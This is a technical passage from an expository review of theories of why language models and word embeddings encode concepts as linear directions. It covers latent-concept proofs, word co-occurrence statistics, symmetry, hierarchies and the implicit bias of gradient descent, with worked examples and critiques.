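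The proof does not fully support the factorisation. Liu and colleagues show that its two sides are close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between distributions but gives little weight to improbable outcomes. But the embedding depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, which can differ greatly for improbable configurations. For example, two concepts with two values each have four configurations, three of which might each have probability 0.001. Each concept then has its unlikely value with probability 0.002, so the product assigns 0.000004, instead of 0.001, to the configuration where both values are unlikely. The divergence is only about 0.005, but the logarithm for that configuration is off by 5.5. If the three probabilities fall to one in a million, the divergence shrinks further and the error in the logarithm grows to 12.4.

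A also discards information. With 27 two-valued concepts there are about 134 million configurations, while the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has vectors with 4,096 entries. A would then have 134 million columns and only 4,096 rows, so a vast number of different log posteriors would map to the same embedding. Even someone who knew A exactly could not, in general, recover the posterior from the embedding. The vectors v for different concepts could also coincide or cancel.

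Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *Concept Component Analysis* that undoing A would not be enough, because the probability of "French" is the sum of the probabilities of all French configurations, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the individual logarithms. They therefore state a new theorem in which the embedding is approximately an affine function of the log posteriors of the separate concepts. For 27 two-valued concepts, this reduces the list of log posteriors from 134 million entries to 54.

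This version requires the context alone to leave almost no uncertainty about any concept. A few opening words rarely determine the topic, the writer's attitude and everything else that shapes the next token. The theorem's supporting lemma on factorisation again proves closeness in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which by itself doesn't guarantee that the logarithms are close. If there are more concepts than embedding dimensions, the same embedding is compatible with many combinations of log posteriors. In that case, *Concept Component Analysis* relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one context.

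### Tests on simulated data and language models

Liu and colleagues first tested their original theory on artificial data. They drew two-valued concepts from random networks of dependencies, converted them into scrambled binary observations and trained a small neural network to predict one observation from the others. With three concepts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts from the network's representation more accurately when there were more observed variables, and so more information about the concepts. Linear classification also worked with four to eight concepts and with denser dependencies. These results fit the theory, but they test whether a linear classifier can recover the concepts, which is a weaker claim than the log-posterior formula. The formula could be tested directly with three two-valued concepts, because their exact posteriors are easy to compute.

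For language models, Liu and colleagues used the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had assembled, each with between 4 and 228 word pairs. For each concept, they computed the difference vector and the weights of a linear classifier that separates the first words of the pairs from the second. Under the theory, a classifier's weights should align with its own concept's difference vector and not with those of other concepts. They scaled all the vectors to length one and calculated the 27-by-27 table of dot products between classifier weights and difference vectors. In models from the Pythia, LLaMA-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, the table was close to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

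Computing the difference vectors and the classifiers from the same word pairs could have inflated this alignment. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Pythia and Llama models, using half of the pairs for the vectors and the other half for the classifiers, and compared the results with a baseline with shuffled labels. The pattern persisted, and it also appeared in Pythia models for eight new, noisier contrasts, including "good" versus "bad" and "authentic" versus "fake".

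This is good evidence that the directions are consistent, but weak evidence about where they come from. A classifier that separates two clusters tends to point from one towards the other. If the clusters are equally spread in every direction, the best classifier points exactly along the difference between their means. A model with consistent difference vectors would therefore tend to pass the test whether or not log posteriors had produced them.

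Liu and colleagues also tried to check their conditions in real models, but the result was inconclusive. They normalised the outputs of 27 concept probes to add up to one and used the result as a stand-in for the posterior. The total variation distances from a reference concept ranged up to 0.29, and their products with |log ε| were all below 0.09. But the value they used for ε was 0.7473, even though they chose it from the low end of the observed values. The theorem requires ε near zero, where |log ε| is large, so the products are small partly because ε is so high. Liu and colleagues do not treat 0.7473 as an estimate of the true ε. The 27 concepts are not mutually exclusive, so forcing their probabilities to add up to one spreads them out.

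*Concept Component Analysis* applies the theory to extracting concepts. Researchers often do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few learned features. The new method instead looks for features that behave like log posteriors, so it applies the sparsity requirement to approximate probabilities rather than to the features themselves. On models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families, its features correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with the outputs of supervised probes for the 27 concepts, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, it often did better than the autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. The theory evidently led to a useful method, but the correlations don't show that the features match the true log posteriors, because the supervised probes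 were themselves linear functions of the same embeddings.

### Sources with linear log odds

The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues is mathematically cleaner. It concerns image classifiers, which use the softmax formula with class labels in place of tokens. Each image comes from a latent vector z on a sphere of radius one, and an unknown process turns z into the image without losing information. Every class y has a centre v_y on the sphere. The latent vectors of that class cluster around the centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v_y·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

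p(y|z) = exp(κ v_y·z) / Σ exp(κ v_y′·z), with the sum over all classes y′.

This is the formula of a next-token predictor, with z as the embedding and κv_y as the unembedding. A classifier that fits the data perfectly is therefore distribution-equivalent to the data source. If the class centres are diverse enough, f(x) must be a linear function of z, by the same linear algebra that underlies Roeder and colleagues' theorem. This result is stronger than theirs because the source, whose log odds are linear in z, replaces one of the two models.

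Reizinger and colleagues simulated such sources and measured how much of the variation in z a linear function of the learned representation could explain. With 100 classes and moderately tight clusters, it explained 99.8% for five latent dimensions, 97.2% for ten and 82.1% for twenty. With five dimensions and very tight clusters, it explained 65.5%. All these sources satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so the lower figures reflect the limits of training on finite data.

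They also tried clusters of the wrong shape, again with five dimensions. Linear recovery stayed at 99.6% for normally distributed clusters but dropped to 85.4% for Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails. In ordinary space, normal clusters with equal spread also have linear log odds, while Laplace clusters don't. Both results are consistent with recovery depending more on linear log odds than on the exact shape of the clusters.

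Zhou and Klindt (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Complete or Sparse* by starting from p(y|z) = softmax(Wz), where z contains the latent variables and W is a fixed matrix. Subtracting W's average row from every row gives a matrix whose rank is the number of latent dimensions that affect the labels. They prove that if the model's vectors have at least this many entries, the part of the optimal representation that affects predictions is linear in z. If the vectors have fewer entries, the optimal representation is in general nonlinear.

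The change is clear in their simulations, where the sources had eight relevant dimensions. Nonlinear encoders fitted the true probabilities better than linear ones when the representation had two, four or six dimensions. With eight or ten, both fitted almost perfectly.

Zhou and Klindt also show that a linear map that discards dimensions can still preserve every concept if at most k latent variables are non-zero at a time and the map doesn't send any non-zero vector with 2k or fewer non-zero entries to zero. The difference between two distinct sparse latent vectors has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the map sends the two vectors to different points. A decoder can therefore recover the original latents, although that decoder is nonlinear.

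### Where the linearity comes from

One objection to these last two theorems is that they assume what they are meant to explain. Zhou and Klindt directly assume that the source has linear log odds, and Reizinger and colleagues choose clusters for which Bayes' rule gives linear log odds. If every latent variable is replaced by its cube, the new variables carry the same information and describe the same data, but neither the log odds nor the optimal representation is linear in them. The theorems therefore establish linearity only for variables in which the log odds are already linear.

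Such variables are also easy to find. If a softmax model fits the data exactly, its own embeddings qualify, and the theorem then implies that an equivalent model's embeddings are linear in the first model's, which is the result of Roeder and colleagues. The theorems add to that result only if the variables with linear log odds are ones that people would recognise, such as gender or topic. That is an empirical claim, which a proof about models can't establish.

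This objection applies less to Liu and colleagues' theory of text, because the theory lets a configuration give the tokens any probabilities. With that freedom, the existence of concepts isn't enough to make the log odds linear, as the example of "le" and "the" shows. The theory therefore also relies on conditions about the remainder, which remove almost all variation from the predictions. Jiang and colleagues also begin with latent concepts, but they explain linear representations partly by the training algorithm.

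Defenders can reply that linear log odds are a natural assumption because they follow from simple accounts of how data arise, such as examples scattered around a typical member of each class. Zhou and Klindt report that linear recovery still works under moderate departures from their assumptions about cluster shape. A theory with idealised premises can also be useful if its predictions are testable. Here the prediction is that concepts people choose without reference to the model will be linear in its representation.

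Reizinger and colleagues tested this on computer-generated images and photographs of objects with known properties. They trained networks to recognise each object's category, then tried to predict its other properties with a linear function. In the Shapes 3D dataset, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.21 from the raw pixels and 0.99 from a trained convolutional network. In photographs from a robotic setup, the correlation for vertical position rose from 0.44 to 0.71. They focused on properties that don't wrap around, because a periodic property such as orientation may need a curved representation.

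The theorem doesn't predict all of these results. In the dSprites dataset, every shape appears at every position, so position doesn't help a classifier recognise the shape. There are also only three shapes, whose log odds can determine at most two dimensions of the representation. A perfect classifier could therefore discard or distort position, yet the correlation for horizontal position was 0.99, up from 0.92 in the raw pixels. The network's architecture or its training must have preserved this information in linear form.

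The test closest to the defenders' reply used ImageNet-X, a set of photographs labelled by people for factors of variation. Linear classifiers could read most of these factors from two standard image networks with better-than-chance accuracy, although some, such as brightness, could also be read from raw pixels or untrained networks. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled factors are probably not the true latent variables. This makes the prediction hard to refute, because a defender could claim that any factor found to be nonlinear is not a true latent variable.

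A stricter test for text would be to name the concept first and then check, without a model, whether the log odds of its word pairs are proportional across the contexts in which people write them.

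## The view that word statistics produce linear structure

The word "ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "she" occurs near "queen" more often than near "king". On one view, regularities in such counts are enough to explain linear structure, because any method that compresses the counts into short vectors will arrange the vectors in a matching pattern. Researchers can look for these regularities in text without training a language model.

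Most of the theory concerns word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn fixed vectors for each word from pairs of words that occur near each other. They don't compute an embedding f(x) for a whole context, so their mathematics is much simpler than a transformer's.

### From equal ratios to parallel differences

Let P(i,j) be the probability that words i and j occur together within a window of, say, ten words, and let P(i) be the overall probability of word i. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is

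PMI(i,j) = log [P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j))].

The pointwise mutual information of two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and log 2 (about 0.69) if they occur together twice as often.

Word2vec stores two vectors for each word. The vector w_i represents word i itself, and c_i represents it as a neighbour of other words. Training raises the dot product w_i·c_j for pairs that occur together in text and lowers it for random pairs. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, build on a result that Levy and Goldberg published in 2014, which says that the training objective reaches its optimum when

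w_i·c_j = PMI(i,j) − log k,

where k is the number of random pairs for each real one. Word2vec thus approximately factorises a table of PMI values, with a row and a column for every word, into two lists of short vectors.

Explanations of word analogies often assume that certain ratios are equal. If "she" is five times as common near "queen" as near "king", it should also be five times as common near "woman" as near "man". The same should hold for every neighbouring word u:

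p(u|king) / p(u|queen) = p(u|man) / p(u|woman).

Since PMI(i,u) = log p(u|i) − log p(u), the logarithm of the left side is PMI(king,u) − PMI(queen,u), and the logarithm of the right side is PMI(man,u) − PMI(woman,u). When we replace each PMI by a dot product, log k cancels, leaving

(w_king − w_queen)·c_u = (w_man − w_woman)·c_u for every word u.

If the vectors c_u span the space, the two differences must be equal. Roeder and colleagues' proof ends with the same step. By Bayes' rule, equal ratios also mean that the log odds of "king" against "queen" near u equal those of "man" against "woman" plus a constant that is the same for every u. The constant depends on how common the four words are. Apart from the constant, this is the condition of proportional log odds for contexts of a single word.

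The derivation needs the dot products to reproduce the PMI table exactly, but vectors with a few hundred entries can only approximate a table for many thousands of words. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, point out that the errors appear larger than the margin by which the right answer to an analogy beats the next-best one. To explain why analogies work anyway, they propose a model of how text arises. A topic vector t of length one drifts slowly, and each word w appears with probability proportional to exp(t·v_w). They assume that the word vectors v_w point evenly in all directions, which makes the total Z in the softmax formula nearly constant. Averaging over all topic vectors gives

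log P(w) ≈ |v_w|²/2d − log Z and log P(w,w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|²/2d − 2 log Z,

where d is the number of entries in each vector. Subtracting log P(w) and log P(w′) from log P(w,w′) leaves PMI(w,w′) ≈ v_w·v_w′/d. Arora and colleagues argue that the even spread of the vectors also dampens the errors in analogies. But their source of text already has linear log odds, like the sources in Reizinger and colleagues' theorem.

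Allen and Hospedales make no such assumption about the source. They show that, for every neighbouring word u,

PMI(queen,u) + PMI(man,u) = PMI(king,u) + PMI(woman,u) + e₁(u) + e₂(u).

The paraphrase error e₁(u) is log [p(u|queen, man) / p(u|king, woman)]. It is small if passages with both "queen" and "man" have the same neighbouring words as passages with both "king" and "woman". The dependence error e₂(u) is small if the two words in each pair depend on each other to a similar degree. In the text8 corpus, the total error was smallest for "queen" among the candidate answers. But the equation holds for any four words, so it doesn't explain why the errors are small for analogies. Allen and Hospedales also assume without proof that word2vec's compression roughly preserves sums of table columns.

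*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives another condition on the counts. PMI(x,y) + log p(x,y) must have the same value for every word pair in the analogy, and the pairs must also meet further conditions that link them to each other. All these results trace parallel differences to a regularity in text, but they don't explain why text has that regularity.

### Attributes that act independently

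Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the equal ratios by assuming that each word has a list of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. Each attribute multiplies how often two words occur together by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute, between 0 and 1. Going from "king" to "queen" changes only the gender factor, and so does going from "man" to "woman", so the ratios are exactly equal.

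Korchinski and colleagues use eigenvectors to find the resulting word vectors. An eigenvector of a table assigns each word a number such that multiplying these numbers by the table scales them all by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are positive, the best approximation with K-entry vectors uses the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each coordinate of a word's vector is then the word's number in one of these eigenvectors times the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

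For example, take four words and two attributes, royalty with strength a and gender with strength b. Factorising the table of ratios P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)), without the logarithm, gives these vectors:

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −√a | −√b | √(ab) |
| woman | 1 | −√a | √b | −√(ab) |
| king | 1 | √a | −√b | −√(ab) |
| queen | 1 | √a | √b | √(ab) |

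"King" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman" in the first three coordinates, but the two differences have opposite signs in the fourth. The eigenvalues are 4, 4a, 4b and 4ab. The last is the smallest, so vectors with three entries omit the fourth coordinate and the two differences are exactly equal. This may fail with more attributes. For example, two attributes of strengths 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72, so the coordinate for their product is included before the coordinate for an attribute of strength 0.1. No vector length then includes every attribute while excluding every product.

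Taking logarithms solves this problem by turning the product of factors into a sum. The PMI table then has no eigenvectors for combinations of attributes. With d attributes there are 2^d possible words, but the rank of the table is at most d + 1. The parallels are also exact whatever the strengths are.

Korchinski and colleagues tested the theory on Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, using a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions in 13 families. Accuracy rose with the number of entries in the vectors, and was higher with logarithms of the ratios than with the raw ratios. In simulations with eight attributes, which give 256 words, accuracy reached 100% once the vectors from the PMI table had eight entries.

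The Wikipedia counts also conflict with Arora and colleagues' assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. If they were, the corresponding eigenvalues of the PMI table would be equal, but Korchinski and colleagues found a wide range. Arora and colleagues, however, report that their own trained vectors are fairly evenly spread. Allen and Hospedales object separately that using one vector per word rules out negative eigenvalues, which PMI tables from typical corpora have.

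The attribute model still partly assumes what it should explain, because attributes that act independently imply equal ratios almost immediately. But it replaces a condition on particular words with a simple hypothesis about the whole vocabulary, and it predicts how accuracy depends on vector length and on the logarithm. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as "bank", don't fit the model well.

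### Why months form a circle

Months, years and places vary along a scale instead of having two values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose that the co-occurrence of two such words depends only on the distance between the months, years or places they name. January and March should then have the same co-occurrence as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves their co-occurrence unchanged.

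This symmetry determines the eigenvectors. Number the months from 1 to 12 and let C(m) be the table entry for two months that are m months apart, counting around the year. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave that completes k cycles a year gives the same wave back:

Σ_j C(i−j) cos(2πkj/12) = λ_k cos(2πki/12), where λ_k = Σ_m C(m) cos(2πkm/12).

The sine wave with the same frequency has the same eigenvalue λ_k. If co-occurrence falls smoothly with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues. The leading coordinates of a month, apart from a constant, are therefore a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year, and they place the months on a circle.

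Four seasons are enough to show the pattern. Let the table entry be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. After removing the constant coordinate, we get

- winter: (0.67, 0, 0.27)
- spring: (0, 0.67, −0.27)
- summer: (−0.67, 0, 0.27)
- autumn: (0, −0.67, −0.27)

The first two coordinates form a circle. The third is a faster wave that alternates between neighbouring seasons and bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same saddle in vectors for the months. For historical years, which don't form a cycle, their theory predicts an open curve with ripples.

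Researchers have presented circles as counterexamples to the idea that models represent concepts linearly. On a circle, the step from January to February is the reverse of the step from July to August, so there is no constant direction for "one month later". A linear probe can still estimate a word's position on the scale by adding waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, so a successful probe doesn't imply that equal steps have the same direction. For many words evenly spaced around a loop and numbered from a fixed starting point, the circle alone accounts for about 61% of the variance in position. The five slowest frequencies, which take up ten coordinates, account for about 89%. Karkada and colleagues prove that the unexplained share of the variance falls at least as fast as 1/r for r coordinates on a one-dimensional scale, and at least as fast as 1/√r on a map.

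They tested these predictions on the English Wikipedia of November 2023, which gave them 2.72 billion words of text and a vocabulary of 25,000. In place of PMI they used

2(P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)),

which is close to PMI for pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts, but always lies between −2 and 2. For both months and years, this quantity depended mainly on the time between the two words and fell roughly exponentially. The vectors for years followed the predicted curves, except for kinks around the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has a great many articles.

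Karkada and colleagues tested linear read-out by fitting probes to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and trying them on 60 others. They repeated this 100 times. The error on the training years fell as the number of coordinates increased, as predicted. The error on the other years peaked when the probes had about as many coordinates as training examples. Regularisation removed this peak, which is a familiar sign of overfitting.

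### What happens when researchers alter the counts

The circle of months does not appear to come only from how often months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level that chance predicts, which made 144 entries of their table zero. Vectors with 1,000 entries still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them closely matched the original values of the zeroed entries.

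The information came from other words. "Ski" is more common near winter months, and "beach" near summer ones. Suppose that each seasonal word i has a time of year t_i around which it is most common:

P(i|t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where t is the time of year and g is a curve that peaks at zero and averages to zero. If two words are independent once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on t_i − t_j. The symmetry then follows from a latent variable instead of being a separate assumption. The eigenvalues for seasonality grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the number of deleted entries stays at 144. With enough seasonal words, the deletion barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

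Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation on a much smaller table of only the months and ten strongly seasonal words. The vectors recovered the order of the months even without the counts between months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not produce the right order. The researchers had chosen the seasonal words by how their vectors related to those of the months, so the success with these words is less surprising. But the test shows that the counts between months and other words contain enough information to restore the circle.

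Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on analogies, following a 2020 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues removed related word pairs from the training text. For each family of analogies, they set the PMI of all matching pairs in the Wikipedia table to zero, and accuracy fell only slightly. Their model explains why. With eight attributes, each word has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone, so deleting these pairs changes one of the 256 entries in each row. The other 255 still reflect the word's gender.

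The simulated analogies also held when much more of the table was removed. With twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed about 98% of the table, and added random noise to the remaining entries. Accuracy was still excellent when the vectors had at least twelve coordinates, but it declined when they had many more, because the additional coordinates contained mostly noise.

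### Hierarchies of concepts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory beyond two-valued attributes and positions on a scale to nested categories, such as "bird" within "animal". They use WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, and assume that two words occur together more often when fewer steps separate them in this hierarchy. In the English Wikipedia, average co-occurrence fell by about 70% with each step, using the same bounded measure as Karkada and colleagues.

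The theory covers symmetric trees, in which, for example, "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal" and each of these splits again. Swapping the plant and animal branches doesn't change any distances, so the table stays the same. Its eigenvectors can therefore be of two kinds, those that give matching nodes in the two branches equal numbers and those that give them opposite numbers. The same argument applies to every lower split. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading eigenvector for a split high in the tree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a lower split, so the broad distinctions come first. The first eigenvector is roughly constant, the next separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish or flowers from trees.

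They sampled trees of 15 words from a vocabulary of 11,735 nouns, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 top-level words, and compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of real vectors. Both their word2vec-style vectors and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a Google transformer with two billion parameters, matched the predictions considerably better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. Using trees of seven words, they could test 144 top-level words, and most again did better than a shuffled baseline.

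Park and colleagues found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the vector for the general concept. They explain this by function, since changing "bird" to "fish" shouldn't affect whether the text is about an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same pattern in vectors that they computed purely from their fitted co-occurrence curve. The right angles were only approximate, even without noise. Near-perpendicular steps are therefore not good evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy, although the model may still use the arrangement.

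### What the learner has to do

Besides regular counts, the theories require a learning method that finds the leading eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues rely on their earlier result that training word2vec is approximately the same as minimising the squared difference between the dot products and the entries of their bounded table. The solution to that problem is known to consist of the leading eigenvectors.

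The deletion experiments depend on this preference. Vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the zeros between months. With only 1,000 entries each for a vocabulary of 25,000, the vectors can only approximate the table, and the best approximation restores the missing pattern. A method that prioritized matching the counts between months would not restore it.

The circle also depends on an assumption beyond the word counts. As with embeddings and unembeddings, an invertible change to word2vec's two sets of vectors can preserve every dot product but stretch the circle into a long, thin ellipse. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by assuming that one set of vectors starts as a rotated copy of the other, which keeps the two sets balanced during gradual training. Exact parallel differences and linear read-out don't need this assumption, because any invertible matrix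 preserves them.

Nava and Wyart avoided the problem for Gemma's unembeddings by whitening them, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction across the vocabulary. Whitening cancels the effect of any invertible matrix, apart from a rotation. Under the diversity condition, all equivalent models whose vectors have the same number of dimensions would therefore give the same results, so the hierarchy in the whitened vectors reflects only the model's predictions. They found a similar hierarchy without whitening, but that one must also depend on the training or the architecture.

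### Whether the theory carries over to transformers

Regular pair counts are not sufficient for parallel differences in a transformer, because a transformer predicts the next token from a whole context, and averaging over pairs of words can remove differences between contexts. Suppose that near some word, "king" and "queen" have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 in half of all contexts, and 0.02 and 0.08 in the other half, while "man" and "woman" always have a probability of 0.05 each. On average, all four words are equally likely, so the pair counts are consistent with equal ratios. But the log odds of "king" against "queen" are 1.39 in half of the contexts and −1.39 in the rest, while those of "man" against "woman" are always zero. No next-token predictor that fits these probabilities exactly can have parallel differences for these two pairs.

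Karkada and colleagues reply that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones, as several other studies have found. They suggest that models may build later computations on these simple correlations. They also looked for the predicted shapes in transformers. In the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a later model from the same family, months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, both in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that produces vectors for whole texts.

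This evidence is encouraging, but it consists mainly of plots that look alike, and some features of the plots come from how Gemma 2 2B divides text into tokens, not from the meanings of the words. The strongest component for the states separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest, so the researchers left it out. The model also processes years digit by digit, which made its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar.

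A theory of fixed word vectors based on pair counts can't explain how a transformer uses context to separate a word's meanings. For example, the word vector for "May" lies away from the circle formed by the other months because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, May stayed out of place when the prompt was only the name of the month. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer as the model used the context to separate the two meanings.

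The results for hierarchy also depend on which vectors are examined. The theory matched Gemma 2B's unembeddings well, and these are fixed vectors for individual tokens, much like those of word2vec. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still better than with shuffled labels. Nava and Wyart used single words as prompts and didn't search for the best layer, so they may have underestimated the match.

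All the deletion experiments used tables of word counts. Neither group trained a transformer on altered text, so the similarity between transformers and word vectors is still a correlation. Some other property of the text could shape both the pair counts and the transformer's vectors.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) brings the theory closer to language models by applying the same kind of analysis to next-token prediction. It describes concepts as principal components of training-data statistics and follows how a simplified model learns them. The exact solutions for this process assume a squared-error loss and small initial weights, whereas language models normally train with cross-entropy, which rewards giving high probability to the actual next token.

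## The view that training produces linear structure

If the log odds of two word pairs are not proportional, no model that fits the text exactly can give the pairs parallel vector differences. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang and colleagues nevertheless found nearly parallel differences in simulations that did not guarantee proportional log odds. They explain that some words are impossible in a given context, but the softmax formula can only make their probabilities arbitrarily small, never zero. Training therefore never reaches an exact fit and keeps lengthening the vectors. The vectors could grow in many directions that reduce the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the standard training method, has an implicit bias towards directions that make the differences parallel.

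### Contexts that settle some concepts and leave others open

Jiang and colleagues assume that a fixed set of two-valued concepts underlies the text. Every token corresponds to one combination of values, so the next token reveals the value of every concept. A context determines some of these values and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. A token's probability is the probability of its combination given the values the context determines. The concepts may depend on each other through a network in which each directly influences only its neighbours.

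Suppose there are two concepts, royalty and gender, and four words:

| What the context settles | "man" | "woman" | "king" | "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Royal | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Female | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Royal and female | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"King" is 1.5 times as probable as "queen" in both contexts that leave gender open. In general, the ratio between any two tokens that remain possible stays the same, because settling a concept eliminates some tokens and scales up the rest by the same factor. A context in this model can rule out one gender or leave the odds between "king" and "queen" unchanged, but it can't shift the odds slightly toward "queen", which real contexts often do.

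### What matched log odds give

The first theorem of Jiang and colleagues resembles the results on word statistics. It assumes that in every context that leaves gender open, the model gives all male–female pairs the same log odds, namely those of male against female overall. For every such context x,

f(x)·(g("king") − g("queen")) = f(x)·(g("man") − g("woman")).

The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the space that these embeddings span. Outside that space, they can point anywhere.

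The words in the table don't meet the assumption. When the context determines none of the concepts, the log odds of "king" against "queen" are log 1.5, or 0.41, but those of "man" against "woman" are log 0.8, or −0.22. They would match if royalty and gender were independent. Jiang and colleagues call the requirement that log odds match in every context "stringent". For dependent concepts they prove a weaker result, which limits the number of dimensions but doesn't guarantee a single direction. If a concept has n neighbours in the network, the projected differences lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, so three neighbours give a bound of eight.

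Even for independent concepts, the theorem shows less than it appears to. It excludes contexts that settle gender, which distinguish "king" from "queen" most sharply. If men and women are equally common overall, the log odds in the remaining contexts are zero, so the projected differences are also zero and only trivially parallel. Independence also doesn't fully establish the assumption. In a context that settles royalty, "man" and "woman" are both impossible, so the text doesn't determine their ratio, yet the theorem requires the model to give that ratio a particular value.

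### What impossible words leave undecided

Contexts that do settle gender can produce parallels without matched log odds, but the text alone doesn't force them to. Suppose that the four words are equally common, and that their unembeddings are

- "man": (0, 0)
- "woman": (3, 0)
- "queen": (2, 2)
- "king": (0, 1)

In a context that shows the next word is royal, let the embedding be a multiple of (−1, 2). With (−1, 2) itself, "king" and "queen" both score 2, "man" scores 0 and "woman" scores −3. As the embedding grows longer, "king" and "queen" remain equally likely and the probabilities of the other two words approach zero, as they should. The other contexts also have suitable embeddings, and the same holds for any four points that form the corners of a convex figure in this order.

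Such a model can fit the text arbitrarily closely, even though the difference between "king" and "queen" is at an angle of about 27 degrees to the difference between "man" and "woman". A model in which the four words form a parallelogram would fit equally well in the limit, so training determines which of the two shapes the model learns.

### How gradient descent can align the differences

To see how training could make this choice, take two contexts that settle only gender, and call their embeddings f(male) and f(female). Let v be the difference g("king") − g("queen"). In the male context, the probability of "queen" divided by that of "king" is exp(−f(male)·v), and it should be zero. In the female context, the inverse ratio exp(f(female)·v) should be zero. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training problem and minimise

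exp(−f(male)·v) + exp(f(female)·v).

This is a small classification problem, in which v must have a positive dot product with one embedding and a negative dot product with the other. The difference between "man" and "woman" has a different starting point but must satisfy the same conditions, because the contexts are the same.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a problem of this kind, if it has a solution, makes v grow without limit while its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. Among all vectors of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smaller of f(male)·v and −f(female)·v as large as possible. This direction depends only on the two embeddings, so all male–female differences converge to it. This is the second theorem of Jiang and colleagues, which holds the embeddings fixed. The theorem as stated requires only that the two embeddings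 differ, but that is not quite enough, because if one were a positive multiple of the other, no v could make both products positive.

Consider an example with f(male) = (2, 0) and f(female) = (0, −2). The loss for v = (v₁, v₂) is exp(−2v₁) + exp(−2v₂). If gradient descent takes very small steps, each coordinate after training time t is

v(t) = ½ log(exp(2v(0)) + 4t).

Here is what happens to two differences that start at right angles:

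| Training time | "king" − "queen" | "man" − "woman" | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 1 | (3.00, 0.80) | (0.80, 3.00) | 0.50 |
| 10 | (3.05, 1.86) | (1.86, 3.05) | 0.89 |
| 100 | (3.34, 3.00) | (3.00, 3.34) | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | (4.20, 4.15) | (4.15, 4.20) | 1.00 |

The exponential loss is largest for the smaller coordinate, so that coordinate grows fastest and catches up, even though the text does not require the two differences to be parallel.

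In a real model, training also changes the embeddings, and Jiang and colleagues show that this tends to align them with the unembeddings. In the simplest case, the loss is L = exp(−u·v), where u stands for f(male) − f(female) and v is again the difference between "king" and "queen". A gradient step of size η adds ηL·v to u and ηL·u to v, which multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + ηL and the difference u − v by 1 − ηL. As the sum grows and the difference shrinks, u and v come to point the same way.

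Their third theorem combines the two effects. Under joint training, all the unembedding differences for a concept become parallel to each other and to the difference between the embeddings. The theorem assumes that all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other and equal in length, which is roughly true of random vectors with many entries.

Applying an invertible matrix can destroy the alignment between embeddings and unembeddings without changing any prediction, so models that make the same predictions need not share it. This alignment is therefore a more distinctive sign of training than parallel differences are.

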